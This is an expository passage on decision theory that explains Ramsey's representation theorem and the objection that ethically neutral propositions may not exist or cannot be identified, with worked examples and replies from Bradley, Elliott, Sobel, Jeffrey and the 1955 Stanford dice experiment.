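# The ethically neutral proposition objection to Ramsey's representation theorem

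## How does Ramsey derive utilities and probabilities from preferences, and why does he need an ethically neutral proposition?

Ramsey's representation theorem is a result in decision theory, the study of how people choose, and ought to choose, when they are unsure what will happen. Frank Ramsey sketched it in "Truth and Probability", an essay he wrote in 1926 that was published in 1931, after his death. His idea was that if a person's preferences are orderly enough, we can use them to measure how strongly that person believes things and how much they value things.

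A person's credence in a proposition P, written bel(P), measures how strongly they believe P on a scale from 0 to 1. The utility of an outcome w measures how much they value w, and is written des(w) because some authors call it "desirability". A representation theorem is a proof that preferences meeting certain axioms can be described by a utility function and, usually, a credence function. After Ramsey, Leonard Savage and Richard Jeffrey proved better-known theorems of this kind.

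The first of Ramsey's eight axioms is that there is at least one "ethically neutral" proposition that the person believes to degree one half. A proposition is ethically neutral for someone if whether it is true makes no difference to how much they value any outcome. The word "ethically" has no moral sense here. Suppes (2006), in *Ramsey's Psychological Theory of Belief*, points out that Ramsey used even "good" and "bad" only for what a person desires or is averse to. Bradley (2004), in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, gives the example of a dust storm on Mars, which has no bearing on any of his earthly concerns. Critics doubt that any proposition is neutral in the sense Ramsey needs, and that anyone could pick one out. How serious this objection is depends on what the neutral proposition is used for.

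### A measure of belief as a basis of action

Ramsey wanted to show that the laws of probability are a logic of partial belief, which anyone's degrees of belief must obey to be consistent. To do this, he first had to explain what it is to believe something to degree 2/3. He proposed that the degree of a belief is "the extent to which we are prepared to act on it". He rejected the view that it is the intensity of a feeling, because the beliefs people hold most strongly often come with hardly any feeling.

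The traditional way to measure a person's degree of belief was to offer them a bet and find the lowest odds they would take. Ramsey thought this method sound in principle but inexact, because an extra pound matters less to someone who already has many, some people like or dislike betting for its own sake, and the offer of a bet may itself change the person's opinion. He therefore replaced money with outcomes, which he at first described as complete possible worlds.

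He also needed a theory connecting belief and desire to choice. He took over what he called a "universally discarded" psychology, on which people act in the way they think most likely to get them what they want. He thought it close enough to the truth to be useful, as Newtonian mechanics is. In modern terms he assumed that people roughly maximize expected utility. Take a gamble that yields outcome w1 if P is true and w2 if it is not, written (w1 if P; w2 if not). Its expected utility is the average of the two utilities, weighted by credence:

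bel(P) × des(w1) + (1 − bel(P)) × des(w2)

This simple version of the formula needs a correction, which is the only reason Ramsey needs ethical neutrality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey* (2019) separates three assumptions in Ramsey's psychological theory: that gambles can be assigned numbers that match the person's preferences, that each number is a weighted average of this sort, and that the two functions in the average are the person's beliefs and desires. Ramsey did not argue for any of them at length, and philosophers dispute whether an argument for expected utility may start from them.

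Ramsey starts from a subject's preferences. He imagined an experimenter who has convinced the subject that he has "the power of the Almighty" and can deliver any world or gamble he offers. Jeffrey objected that coming to believe this would badly disturb the subject's beliefs before the measuring began. Bradley replies that the subject need not believe it and only has to say what she would prefer if the offers were real. This relies on introspection more than a strict behaviourist would like.

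### From choices to numbers

A preference between gambles depends on both belief and desire. Suppose that Ann is indifferent between an evening watching a film and a gamble that yields a concert if it rains and an evening of laundry if it does not. If the laundry has a utility of 0 and the film 25, her indifference fits a credence of 1/4 in rain and a utility of 100 for the concert, since 1/4 × 100 = 25. It fits a credence of 1/2 and a utility of 50 equally well, because it gives only one equation for two unknowns, her credence in rain and the utility of the concert.

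Ramsey's way out was to find one proposition whose credence he could fix before he knew any utilities. Let P be the proposition that a certain coin lands heads, and suppose for now that Ann does not care in the least how it lands. She prefers the concert to the laundry. The experimenter offers her two gambles with the prizes swapped: (concert if heads; laundry if tails) and (laundry if heads; concert if tails). If she thought heads likelier she would want the concert on heads, and if she thought tails likelier she would want it on tails. She is in fact indifferent, so her credence in heads must be one half. In general, indifference between the swapped gambles means that

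bel(P) × des(w1) + (1 − bel(P)) × des(w2) = bel(P) × des(w2) + (1 − bel(P)) × des(w1)

and this rearranges to

(2 × bel(P) − 1) × (des(w1) − des(w2)) = 0

One of the two factors must be zero. The second is not zero, because Ann is not indifferent between w1 and w2, so the first must be, which means bel(P) = 1/2. We will call this the swap test.

With a half-believed proposition in hand, Ramsey could say what it is for two gaps in utility to be equal. By his definition, the gap between w1 and w2 equals the gap between w3 and w4 just when the person is indifferent between (w1 if P; w4 if not) and (w2 if P; w3 if not). MacBride, Marion and colleagues (2023), in *Notes to Frank Ramsey*, set out the algebra. Both gambles give each prize a weight of one half, so the weights drop out:

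des(w1) + des(w4) = des(w2) + des(w3)

des(w1) − des(w2) = des(w3) − des(w4)

Suppose Ann is indifferent between (concert if heads; laundry if tails) and (dinner with friends if heads; film if tails). By switching from the first gamble to the second, she would lose the difference in value between the concert and dinner if the coin lands heads, and gain the difference between the film and laundry if it lands tails. Since she is indifferent and thinks heads and tails equally likely, the loss and the gain are the same size. This is the equal-difference relation, and it no longer involves her credences.

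The zero and unit of the utility scale are free choices, as on a thermometer, so let the laundry be 0 and the concert 100. The experimenter looks for an outcome that Ann finds exactly as good as (concert if heads; laundry if tails). Suppose this is a walk by the river, which is then worth 50. If Ann finds dinner exactly as good as (concert if heads; walk if tails), it lies halfway between 50 and 100, at 75. The film needs no separate test, because the earlier comparison showed that it exceeds the laundry by as much as the concert exceeds dinner, which is 25. The film is therefore worth 25. Further halving makes the scale as fine as one likes. To extend it upwards, the experimenter finds an outcome so good that the concert lies halfway between it and the laundry; that outcome is worth 200. An outcome so bad that the laundry lies halfway between it and the concert is worth −100.

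Only now did Ramsey turn to belief in general. If a sure outcome is exactly as good as (w1 if P; w2 if not), then

des(sure outcome) = bel(P) × des(w1) + (1 − bel(P)) × des(w2)

and, solving for the credence,

bel(P) = (des(sure outcome) − des(w2)) / (des(w1) − des(w2))

P no longer has to be neutral, but Ramsey added in a footnote that w1 must then include the truth of P and w2 its falsity. Ann's credence in rain shows why. She would have to walk to the concert, so a concert on a wet Saturday is worth only 75 to her, the same as the dinner. Laundry on a dry Saturday is still worth 0. She is indifferent between the film and the gamble on rain, so her credence in rain is (25 − 0) / (75 − 0) = 1/3. Ignoring the weather and using 100 for the concert would have wrongly given 1/4.

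Changing the utility scale does not change the credence. If every utility is doubled and raised by 10, the film is worth 60, the wet concert 160 and the laundry 10, so the credence is still 50/150, or 1/3. Ramsey had to assume that any suitable outcomes would give the same credence for the same proposition, and that each gamble has a sure outcome the person values equally. He then used gambles with three possible prizes to define conditional credence, and derived the familiar laws of probability, such as that a person's credences in P and in not-P add up to 1.

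### The eight axioms

The derivation works only for someone whose preferences have the right pattern, and the axioms describe that pattern. Elliott (2017), in *Ramsey Without Ethical Neutrality*, restates them in modern notation. In words they are:

1. There is at least one ethically neutral proposition that the agent believes to degree one half.
2. It does not matter which such proposition one uses: if the agent is indifferent between two gambles on one of them, she is indifferent between the same gambles on any other. Also, if the gap between w1 and w2 equals the gap between w3 and w4, then she prefers w1 to w2 just when she prefers w3 to w4, and is indifferent within one pair just when she is indifferent within the other.
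3. Indifference is transitive: if A is as good as B and B as good as C, then A is as good as C.
4. Equality of gaps is transitive in the same way.
5. For any three outcomes there is a fourth, unique up to indifference, such that the gap between the first and the fourth equals the gap between the second and the third.
6. For any two outcomes there is a third exactly halfway between them, again unique up to indifference.
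7. Any progression has a limit. Ramsey called this continuity and did not explain it; one guess is that for every gamble there is an outcome exactly as good.
8. An "Archimedean" axiom, which Ramsey named without stating. Its usual job is to rule out outcomes that are infinitely better or worse than others.

Axiom 3 is a rationality axiom, which a rational agent is supposed to obey. Axioms 5 and 6 are structural axioms, which require a rich enough set of outcomes for the proof. An agent isn't irrational because her world lacks a midpoint, and Ann's experimenter was lucky to find the walk by the river. Axiom 1 looks structural too.

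Ramsey said that preferences meeting the axioms can be measured on a utility scale, but he did not write out the proof. He remarked that filling in the details would be like "working out to seven places of decimals a result only valid to two". Bradley supplies them using a theorem that goes back to the German mathematician Otto Hölder. Roughly, if the gaps between things can be ordered, and the ordering behaves like that of differences between numbers, then some numerical scale reproduces it, and the scale is unique except for its zero and unit. Most of Ramsey's axioms are there to make his gaps behave this way. Bradley thinks Ramsey would have known Hölder's work, while Suppes thinks it unlikely.

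Axioms 2, 4, 5 and 6 depend on axiom 1 because they refer either to equal gaps or directly to neutral propositions, and Ramsey defined equal gaps through gambles on a neutral, half-believed proposition. If no such proposition exists, no two gaps count as equal. Axioms 5 and 6 are then false, because they require outcomes with equal gaps between them, and axioms 2 and 4 are only vacuously true, because there is nothing for them to apply to. Elliott concludes that the whole system fails without axiom 1.

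Ann passed the swap test with one pair of prizes, the concert and the laundry. Ramsey also assumes that a proposition that passes with one pair passes with every pair. He wrote that this holds "by an axiom", but it is not among his eight axioms, and Elliott finds that it does not seem to follow from them. It does follow if we already accept the expected utility formula, but otherwise it has to be added as a condition on preferences.

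### What goes wrong without neutrality

All the algebra so far treated the utility of a prize as the same whether or not P is true. For the coin that was a supposition. In general the agent gets w1 together with P, or w2 together with not-P, and the correct value of (w1 if P; w2 if not) is

bel(P) × des(w1 & P) + (1 − bel(P)) × des(w2 & not-P)

In Elliott's example, someone may get a puppy or a kitten, and P is the proposition that puppies spread disease and kittens do not. The value of getting a puppy depends heavily on whether P is true.

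The swap test can then give a false reading. Suppose Bob supports a football team, and let P be the proposition that it wins tonight. An evening at the pub (w1) is worth 10 to him if the team wins and 6 if it does not. An evening at home (w2) is worth 7 if it wins and 5 if it does not. His credence in a win is only 1/4. The swapped gambles come out as follows:

(pub if win; home if not) = 1/4 × 10 + 3/4 × 5 = 6.25

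(home if win; pub if not) = 1/4 × 7 + 3/4 × 6 = 6.25

Bob is indifferent between the two gambles and prefers the pub to home whatever the result, so he passes the test. An experimenter who didn't check for neutrality would wrongly record his credence as one half. If his credence really were one half, he would fail the test, because the first gamble would be worth 7.5 to him and the second 6.5.

The mistake causes further errors when the experimenter uses P with other prizes. Suppose a coat is worth 8 to Bob and a book is worth 4, whatever the score. The midpoint is 6, but the gamble (coat if win; book if not) is worth 1/4 × 8 + 3/4 × 4 = 5, so the experimenter would place an outcome worth 5 halfway between the coat and the book. If the prizes are swapped, the gamble is worth 7. Bob is not indifferent between these two gambles, so Ramsey's unlisted assumption that if indifference holds for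 one pair of prizes, it holds for every pair, also fails.

The swap test cannot use prizes that already include the truth or falsity of P, the device that worked for Ann and the rain. As Elliott explains, each prize has to appear once on the side where P is true and once on the side where it is false. If w1 already includes P, then the gamble that yields w1 when P is false is impossible. Complete possible worlds are ruled out for the same reason, since every world settles whether P is true. Ramsey saw this and added in a footnote that the outcomes in the test must be compatible with both P and its negation. They are near-worlds, specified in every respect except whether P is true. Because the prizes leave P open, the agent's feelings about P can affect the measurement.

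Full neutrality is nevertheless more than the arithmetic requires. With the correct values put in, Bob is indifferent between the swapped gambles just when

bel(P) × (des(w1 & P) − des(w2 & P)) = (1 − bel(P)) × (des(w1 & not-P) − des(w2 & not-P))

The first bracket is the gap between the two prizes if P is true, and the second is the gap if P is false. For Bob the gaps are 3 and 1, and a credence of 1/4 balances them. If the gaps were equal and not zero, they would cancel and leave bel(P) = 1/2. So the swap test requires only that P not change the gap between the prizes, even if P matters a great deal in itself. Suppose the pub were worth 10 with a win and 6 without, and home were worth 7 with a win and 3 without. A win would then be worth 4 units to Bob in either place, but he would still pass the test only at a credence of 1/2. The definition of equal differences also works with such a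 proposition, provided that P leaves all the gaps between the outcomes unchanged.

Ramsey could not simply ask for a proposition that leaves the differences in utility between outcomes unchanged. He needs the proposition to define equal differences, so he cannot use equal differences to choose it. His own definition of neutrality relied on "atomic" propositions, a notion from Wittgenstein's logic, but the working idea in Elliott and in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that P is neutral if the agent is indifferent between w, w with P, and w with not-P, for every outcome w that leaves P open. Such a P changes no utilities, so it changes no differences between them. This definition avoids the circularity because we can identify indifference from the agent's ranking of outcomes, before introducing any gambles or numbers.

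## Do ethically neutral propositions exist, and how could one be identified?

Ramsey gave no sustained argument that an ethically neutral proposition exists. As Suppes notes, he assumed this as his first axiom. The axiom's plausibility depends on the range of cases in which the agent must not care whether the proposition is true. Ramsey's definition covers pairs of complete worlds, Bradley's covers every proposition, and a narrower one that Elliott discusses covers only very specific outcomes.

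### Ramsey's definition and logical atomism

Ramsey called a proposition ethically neutral for someone if two possible worlds that differ only in whether it is true are always of equal value to that person. To make sense of "differ only", he relied on logical atomism, which he took from Wittgenstein. On this theory, each atomic proposition can be true or false whatever the others are. All other propositions combine atomic ones using "and", "or" and "not", and a list of the true atomic propositions settles everything about a world.

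With three atomic propositions there are eight possible worlds, which form four pairs that differ only in whether the first proposition is true. That proposition is ethically neutral for Ann if she is indifferent between the two worlds in each pair. With n atomic propositions there are 2^n worlds and 2^(n−1) pairs to check.

On Ramsey's definition, a compound proposition is neutral if all the atomic propositions in it are. Elliott credits the philosopher Rachael Briggs with noticing that this definition can treat logically equivalent propositions differently. If P is neutral and Q is not, then "P, and either Q or not-Q" is equivalent to P but fails the definition because it contains Q. Whether a proposition is neutral would then depend on how one writes it down.

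The usual candidates are hard to fit into this scheme. "The coin lands heads" and "the coin lands tails" cannot both be true, so they are not independent and cannot both be atomic. If heads is a compound of atomic propositions, it is ethically neutral for Ann only if she is indifferent to every one of them, and nobody has listed those propositions.

The philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel argued in 1998 that hardly any proposition passes Ramsey's test. His example was the proposition that Dan Quayle, a former US vice-president, has an even number of hairs on his head. Sobel did not care about Quayle's hair, but in some possible worlds he has bet money on whether the number is even, and there it matters to him. Since one can imagine a bet on any proposition, he concluded that no atomic proposition is neutral for any of us.

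Elliott replies that Sobel is comparing the wrong worlds. Suppose Sobel has bet $100 on an even number. In one world the number is even and he collects. In the world paired with it, the number is odd and everything else at the atomic level is the same, so he collects there too, although he has lost the bet. If he cares only about the money, he has no reason to prefer either world.

This answers Sobel's example, but it doesn't work for everyone. A person who minds being paid by mistake will prefer the world in which he really won. So will a person who likes to be right, if he believes in both worlds that the number is even, since that belief is true in only one of them. For almost any proposition, there are worlds in which the agent believes it. Almost no proposition would therefore be neutral, on Ramsey's definition, for someone who values true belief for its own sake, however slightly.

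The reply also depends on logical atomism, which most philosophers have given up. Without it, we need another account of what stays the same when the number of hairs changes. We might ask what would have happened if the number had been odd. Sobel would then have lost his bet and paid up, so his objection succeeds. Or we might stipulate that the payout stays fixed, along with everything else the agent cares about. This protects the reply but counts far too many propositions as neutral. Ann, for example, would not care whether her lottery ticket wins if her bank balance and everything else she values were held fixed. Elliott's reply therefore needs a principled list of what to hold fixed, which atomism supplied. Ramsey thought that he could restate his theory without atomism, but he did not do so.

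### Indifference whatever else is true

Bradley offers a definition that does without atoms. Writing ~ for indifference, P is neutral if, for every proposition Q that is compatible with both P and not-P,

(P & Q) ~ Q ~ (not-P & Q)

Let P be the proposition that a certain coin lands heads, and Q the proposition that there are dogs. Most people would think dogs and heads exactly as good as dogs and tails. Tautologies and contradictions also pass the test for ethical neutrality, but only because no Q is compatible both with them and with their negations. Ramsey can't use them because he needs a proposition with a credence of one half.

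Bradley saw that this definition must not extend to gambles. If Ann wants A, then the truth of P affects her attitude to the prospect "A if P", because that prospect amounts to getting A when P is true. No proposition is neutral towards every gamble, so he required neutrality only towards other propositions.

That restriction is not enough, because an ordinary proposition can have the same structure as a gamble. Elliott gives a counterexample for which he thanks Briggs and the philosopher Alan Hájek. Let Q be the proposition that either the coin lands heads and I receive $100,000, or it does not land heads and I get kicked in the shins. Q is compatible with both heads and tails. "Heads and Q" means heads and $100,000, while "tails and Q" means tails and a kick. Hardly anyone is indifferent between these, so heads is not ethically neutral.

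Nothing here depends on coins. Take any P that could be true or false, and any two outcomes w1 and w2 that leave P open. Let Q be "either P and w1, or not-P and w2". If P were neutral in Bradley's sense, then

w1 ~ (P & w1), because P is neutral towards w1

(P & w1) ~ (not-P & w2), because these are the same as "P & Q" and "not-P & Q"

(not-P & w2) ~ w2, because P is neutral towards w2

and so w1 ~ w2. The agent would have to be indifferent between any two outcomes that leave P open. But the swap test needs two such outcomes that she does not value equally. On Bradley's definition, then, the first axiom contradicts itself, provided that the agent can consider every "either ... or" combination and that her indifference is transitive.

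Bradley's defence is more relaxed. He grants that perhaps no proposition is neutral, but says that some are clearly "good approximations" and that an idealised theory may assume that a few neutral ones exist. He thinks this is less demanding than Savage's assumption of state-independence, on which every outcome has the same utility whatever else is true of the world. Elliott answers that no proposition even comes close. For each candidate there are countless Qs that break the indifference, and the failure can be arbitrarily large. Replacing $100,000 with $100 million, for example, makes it far larger for the same coin.

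Elliott is right about the definition as Bradley wrote it. An approximation has to be nearly right across the cases the definition covers, and this one is far off in many of them. But the troublesome Qs all mention P and were constructed to make P matter. Bradley's claim is much more plausible for the prizes an experimenter would actually offer, such as a concert or a walk by the river.

### Indifference over specific outcomes

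The derivation uses Elliott's refined definition, on which P has to be neutral only towards outcomes that leave it open. Ramsey's outcomes are very specific, and the proposition about the money and the kick is not one of them, because it covers two quite different courses of events. No gamble therefore has it as a prize, so it doesn't matter whether P is neutral towards it, and the counterexample fails.

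It also gives Elliott's reply to Sobel a new basis. An outcome that specifies everything except the number of hairs already includes what Sobel was paid. People who mind being paid by mistake, or being wrong, are still a problem, because the same outcome also specifies what they bet on and what they believed.

The swap test already rules out complete worlds as outcomes, and they would also make this definition trivial. A complete world leaves no proposition open, so every proposition would automatically count as neutral, including the proposition that Ann will be in agony tomorrow. Elliott therefore sets aside such trivial cases and asks for propositions that are neutral towards at least some outcomes that leave them open.

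Ramsey's definition of equal differences requires more of outcomes than his first axiom guarantees. To establish that the walk lies halfway in value between the concert and the laundry, Ramsey compares (concert if P; laundry if not) with (walk if P; walk if not). The second gamble yields the walk whether or not P is true, so the walk must also leave P open. Elliott shows that, unless we allow preferences between impossible gambles, every outcome must leave open at least one neutral proposition with a credence of one half. The axiom guarantees only that such a proposition exists.

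It is hard to tell whether any proposition meets the refined definition, partly because Ramsey was vague about what the outcomes are. Given an arbitrary proposition, we cannot even say whether any outcome leaves it open. We could stipulate that, for each of a wide range of propositions, some detailed outcomes leave only that proposition open. Elliott points out that this still gives us no reason to think that a particular person is indifferent to one of these propositions in all such outcomes, let alone that she also believes it to degree one half. The axiom that such a proposition exists is neither a requirement of rationality nor a consequence of Ramsey's assumption that people maximize expected utility. Elliott allows that a rational agent may satisfy it, but he wants a reason to think that most do.

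The best candidate for an ethically neutral proposition is one about a remote event. Elliott imagines a coin tossed long ago and far away, on which nobody bet and which had no significant effect on history. Very plausibly, a person with no interest in coins would value that world just as much if the coin had landed the other way. But this establishes her indifference in only one setting. For the proposition to be neutral, she must be indifferent to how the coin landed in every outcome that leaves the toss open, including any in which her fortune or her friend's reputation depended on it. The more varied the outcomes, the less likely it is that any proposition is neutral towards them all. If the outcomes are a few small sums of money, a proposition about a coin toss may well qualify.

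### Finding one

An experimenter could use a single pair of prizes to show that a proposition is not neutral for Ann, by finding that she prefers a concert with heads to the same concert with tails. But even if a proposition is neutral for her, no finite number of choices could show it, because she might care whether it is true with the next outcome. Ramsey's axioms put a third outcome halfway in value between any two, so if she prefers anything to anything else, there are infinitely many outcomes to check.

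This alone isn't fatal, because scientists accept many generalisations that they cannot check case by case. But Ramsey offered his procedure as a way to define credence as well as measure it. An experimenter who assumes that the coin is neutral is already guessing about Ann's desires, and every number derived afterwards depends on that guess.

Jeffrey objected that convincing the subject of our power to control outcomes would disturb the beliefs we want to measure. It could also affect whether a proposition is neutral for her. In Bradley's illustration, we would have to persuade someone that we can make tomorrow sunny if a coin lands heads and snowy if it lands tails, which would give her a new reason to care how the coin lands. The objection is awkward for Ramsey because he had made the same complaint about bets.

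Bradley replies that the subject can answer hypothetically, and he distinguishes this from two other methods. In one, the subject reports her degrees of belief by introspection, which Ramsey thought unreliable. In the other, the experimenter only records choices, a method Bradley calls "just as applicable to earthworms as to philosophers". On his reading of Ramsey, the experimenter asks which of various possibilities the subject would prefer to be true, and works out her credences and utilities from the ranking. Elliott adds that we might ask her not to change her credences while she answers.

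This deals with Jeffrey's objection if people can follow such instructions. It also makes neutrality easier to look for, since Ann can tell us that she does not care how the coin lands. But if we trust her general report about what she cares about, it is hard to see why we should distrust her when she says heads and tails seem equally likely. Bradley thinks Ramsey also distrusted introspection about comparisons of likelihood, which is why Ramsey needed the swap test.

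### Dice marked with nonsense syllables

In 1954 the philosophers Donald Davidson and Patrick Suppes and the psychologist Sidney Siegel ran an experiment at Stanford that used Ramsey's method with real money. They needed an event that their subjects believed to degree one half. As Moscati explains in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*, they could not assume that a fair coin would seem fair to the person betting on it, because psychologists had found that people distort even simple odds.

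*Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility* (Davidson, Siegel and Suppes, 1955) describes a search for an ethically neutral event. The experimenters tried a coin, then an ordinary die with odd against even numbers, then two coins with matching against non-matching faces. Each time, most subjects preferred one outcome to the other. So the experimenters had a die made with the syllable ZOJ on three faces and ZEJ on the other three, and two more dice with the pairs WUH and XEQ, and QUG and QUJ. Earlier research had found that these syllables call almost nothing to mind.

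The subjects were 19 male students who had signed up with the university's employment service for jobs such as stapling, at a dollar an hour. On arrival, each could choose to gamble with his two dollars of wages instead, and only one person refused. The experimenters offered each subject about fifteen pairs of gambles, most of which were swap tests with small sums of money.

A subject had to choose one gamble, so he could not express indifference. The experimenters therefore made one of the swapped gambles a cent better. In one offer, the first gamble paid 5 cents on ZOJ and lost 5 on ZEJ, while the second lost 5 cents on ZOJ and paid 6 on ZEJ. A subject who thinks the syllables equally likely should take the second. If he does, and each cent is worth the same to him, his credence in ZOJ is at most 11/21, or about 0.52. If he also takes the better gamble when the extra cent is on ZOJ, his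 credence is at least 10/21, or about 0.48.

All 19 subjects passed. For 15 of them, the experimenters constructed a utility scale for money that passed their consistency checks. Of the other four, two were reluctant to gamble with their pay, and two were tense and seemed aware that they were choosing erratically. The experimenters also used a four-sided die to measure seven subjects' credence in an event with a true probability of one quarter. Five gave consistent answers, and four of those five had a credence a little below one quarter.

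The failure of the ordinary coin shows how hard it is to tell belief from desire in such tests. If a subject bets on heads, he may think heads is likelier or he may enjoy winning on heads more than winning on tails, and his choices fit either explanation. A simple liking for heads would not affect his choices, because it adds the same value to both gambles. The nonsense syllables gave subjects little reason for either attitude, which is a better reason to treat the dice as neutral than the choices themselves.

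Even then, after the same syllable came up three times in a row, most subjects temporarily thought it less likely to come up again. The experimenters therefore switched dice after every throw, and later delayed the throws until the subject had made all his choices.

Davidson and colleagues described their set of alternatives as "extremely limited and special". In a typical series of swap tests, the sums ranged from a loss of 11 cents to a gain of 17 cents. The experiment is good evidence for Bradley's view that some propositions are close enough to neutral for practical measurement, at least when the prizes are small sums of money. It does not test the outcomes that worry Elliott, since no more than a student's wages for the afternoon depended on ZOJ.

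## Can utilities and probabilities be measured without ethically neutral propositions?

Ramsey needed a proposition that Ann believes to degree one half and does not care about. Later authors have weakened each of these requirements separately, and Jeffrey made both unnecessary by giving up gambles. Every proposal has a drawback, usually that it requires a richer set of outcomes or propositions than any real person thinks about.

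### Neutrality towards a few outcomes

To find out whether the difference in utility between w1 and w2 equals that between w3 and w4, Ramsey's experimenter compares two gambles whose only prizes are those four worlds. The comparison isn't affected by whether P matters to Ann in other worlds. Sobel therefore suggested a weaker first axiom, which Elliott restates: for every four worlds, there is a half-believed proposition that is neutral with respect to those four. The proposition can differ from one set of four worlds to another. For example, if Sobel has bet on Quayle's hair in one of the worlds, the experimenter can use a proposition about a coin toss instead of one about Quayle's hair.

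Using several propositions requires a new assumption. Suppose we use one coin to show that the gap between the concert and dinner equals the gap between the film and the laundry, and another coin to show that the second gap equals some third gap. We can infer that the first and third gaps are equal only if Ann treats the two coins alike. Elliott himself objects to the definition. A complete world already settles whether P is true, so Sobel has to explain what it means for P to be neutral towards that world, and his explanation relies on logical atomism.

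The credence of one half is a separate requirement, and an experimenter can do without it. In 1996 the decision theorists Peter Wakker and Daniel Deneffe published the trade-off method, which compares gaps in utility using an event of any probability between 0 and 1. Take two fixed prizes, r and a better one, R. Starting from some outcome x0, the experimenter looks for an x1, and then an x2, such that

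(x1 if P; r if not) ~ (x0 if P; R if not)

(x2 if P; r if not) ~ (x1 if P; R if not)

In both comparisons, an improvement if P is true exactly makes up for getting r instead of R if P is false. So

bel(P) × (des(x1) − des(x0)) = (1 − bel(P)) × (des(R) − des(r)) = bel(P) × (des(x2) − des(x1))

and bel(P) cancels, which leaves two equal steps. If Ann's credence in P is 1/4 and the fixed prizes are 10 units apart, each step is 30 units, because 1/4 × 30 = 3/4 × 10. The experimenter can tell that the steps are equal without knowing any of these numbers.

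Neutrality is still an issue, though a smaller one. Ann only gets x0, x1 or x2 together with P, so the steps between them are equal when P is true, even if she cares about P a great deal. The experimenter can infer that the steps are also equal when P is false only if P leaves them unchanged, or if there is some way to match outcomes in which P is true with outcomes in which it is false.

### Ranking propositions instead of gambles

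In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), Jeffrey had people rank propositions by how much they would welcome the news that each was true. The mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the axioms. As Elliott (2024), in *The Measurement of Subjective Probability*, sets out, the value of a proposition on this theory is an average of the values of the different ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each is if the proposition is true. For two incompatible propositions A and B,

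des(A or B) = (bel(A) × des(A) + bel(B) × des(B)) / (bel(A) + bel(B))

Ethical neutrality is not an issue, because there is no prize whose value a separate condition could change. The value of A already reflects everything Ann expects to go with A. She does not need to imagine an experimenter with the power of the Almighty, either.

Jeffrey's counterpart to the swap test tests whether a person considers two propositions equally probable. Suppose Ann values A and B equally but values C differently, and C is incompatible with both. If she is indifferent between "A or C" and "B or C", she considers A and B equally probable.

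Say she has a raffle ticket that can win at most one prize. News that she has won the lamp (A) or the umbrella (B) is worth 10, and news that she has won the bicycle (C) is worth 40. Her credence is 0.2 in the lamp and 0.1 in the bicycle. If she hears only that she has won one of those two, the news is worth

(0.2 × 10 + 0.1 × 40) / 0.3 = 20

"Umbrella or bicycle" is also worth 20 if her credence in the umbrella is 0.2. If it were 0.5, the news would be worth only

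(0.5 × 10 + 0.1 × 40) / 0.6 = 15

because she would then think it much more likely that she had won the umbrella than the bicycle. The two pieces of news are equally good only if the bicycle is equally likely given either of them, and so only if bel(A) = bel(B). The test assumes that she gives C some credence.

To compare credences more finely, the experimenter splits propositions into equally probable parts, and then splits those parts. Bolker's axioms therefore require that every possible proposition divide endlessly into more specific ones. This is an odd assumption about what a person can have preferences over, and it rules out complete worlds, which have no more specific parts.

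Jeffrey's other difficulty is that preferences do not always fix the credences. Suppose Ann's employer is about to announce a pay rise, no change or a pay cut. Two quite different descriptions fit her preferences:

| News | Credence, first description | Utility, first description | Credence, second description | Utility, second description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay rise | 1/4 | 1 | 3/8 | 2/3 |
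| No change | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Pay cut | 1/4 | −1 | 1/8 | −2 |

"Rise or no change" is worth 1/3 on the first description and 2/7 on the second. "Rise or cut" is worth 0 on both. "No change or cut" is worth −1/3 on the first and −2/5 on the second. All the propositions come in the same order on both descriptions, so we cannot tell from Ann's ranking whether she thinks a rise and a cut are equally likely or a rise is three times as likely as a cut.

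Adding more propositions does not solve this problem. If a proposition certain to be true has utility 0, we can multiply the credence in each proposition A by 1 + c × des(A) and divide its utility by the same factor without changing the ranking, for any number c that keeps all the credences positive. The table uses c = 1/2. The test for equal probability still works because propositions with equal utility have their credences multiplied by the same factor, but it cannot compare propositions that differ in utility, such as the rise and the cut. The problem disappears if utility has neither an upper nor a lower limit, since any c other than 0 would then make some credence negative. Elliott counts it in favour of Ramsey's method that it fixes credences uniquely without this assumption.

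One remedy, which Elliott connects with the philosopher James Joyce, is to ask Ann directly which propositions she finds equally likely. Her credence in P is one half if she finds P as likely as not-P. This also removes the need for neutrality, but Elliott thinks it would make much of Ramsey's method redundant. If her judgements of likelihood are orderly and detailed enough, a theorem of Bruno de Finetti's yields numerical credences from them without using her preferences.

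Bradley (1998), in *A representation theorem for a decision theory with conditionals*, found a remedy that uses only preferences. He added conditional sentences, such as "if it rains, there will be no match", to the things Ann ranks. Her preferences then determine her credences uniquely, and her utilities once a zero and unit are chosen. Ramsey's gambles are themselves pairs of conditionals, so Jeffrey lost useful information when he dropped gambles.

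### Propositions as prizes

In his 2004 reconstruction of Ramsey, Bradley keeps the gambles but replaces complete worlds with propositions that specify everything the agent cares about. He adds a principle, which he calls conditionalism, that for any propositions P and Q there is a proposition R such that Ann values "P and R" exactly as much as Q. If P is that it rains on her birthday and Q is that she goes to the concert, R has to be good enough that she values rain on her birthday together with R as much as the concert.

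Conditionalism repairs Ramsey's proof that credences obey the laws of probability. Ramsey had assumed that, for any value, there is a world of that value in which P is true and another in which P is false. Bradley points out that this contradicts the rest of Ramsey's framework. A proposition that describes one world completely is true only in that world, so it cannot be true in worlds of every value. With less specific prizes, Bradley can make the assumption without contradiction.

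He defends conditionalism by arguing that whether something is good or bad always depends on the conditions in which we expect it to come about. But conditionalism cannot hold for every proposition. If P is the proposition that whatever happens tomorrow will be worth less than 10 to Ann, nothing we add to P can make it worth 50. Like Bolker's axioms, conditionalism also requires that propositions be endlessly divisible, because we could not add anything to a complete description of a world to change its value. In *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory*, Bradley (2006) concedes that a closely related condition is far from weak, though he regards its role in his proof as technical.

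Conditionalism does not remove the neutrality assumption, which the 2004 reconstruction still makes. The 2006 theory covers preferences over conditionals in general, and both Ramsey's expected utility formula and Jeffrey's averaging formula follow from it. It also relies on what Bradley calls "neutral prospects", but these no longer have to be neutral towards everything. His axiom is that for any five prospects, there are two propositions believed to degree 1/2 that are neutral towards all five.

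This deals with the counterexample about the $100,000 and the kick in the shins, because the experimenter now starts with the prospects and can then look for a coin that none of them involves. Bradley's later work therefore still requires neutrality, but only locally, as Sobel's axiom does.

### Elliott's equally valued outcomes

The swap test uses each prize twice, once with P and once with not-P. In his 2017 article, Elliott proposed using two equally valued prizes instead, so that each can already settle whether P is true.

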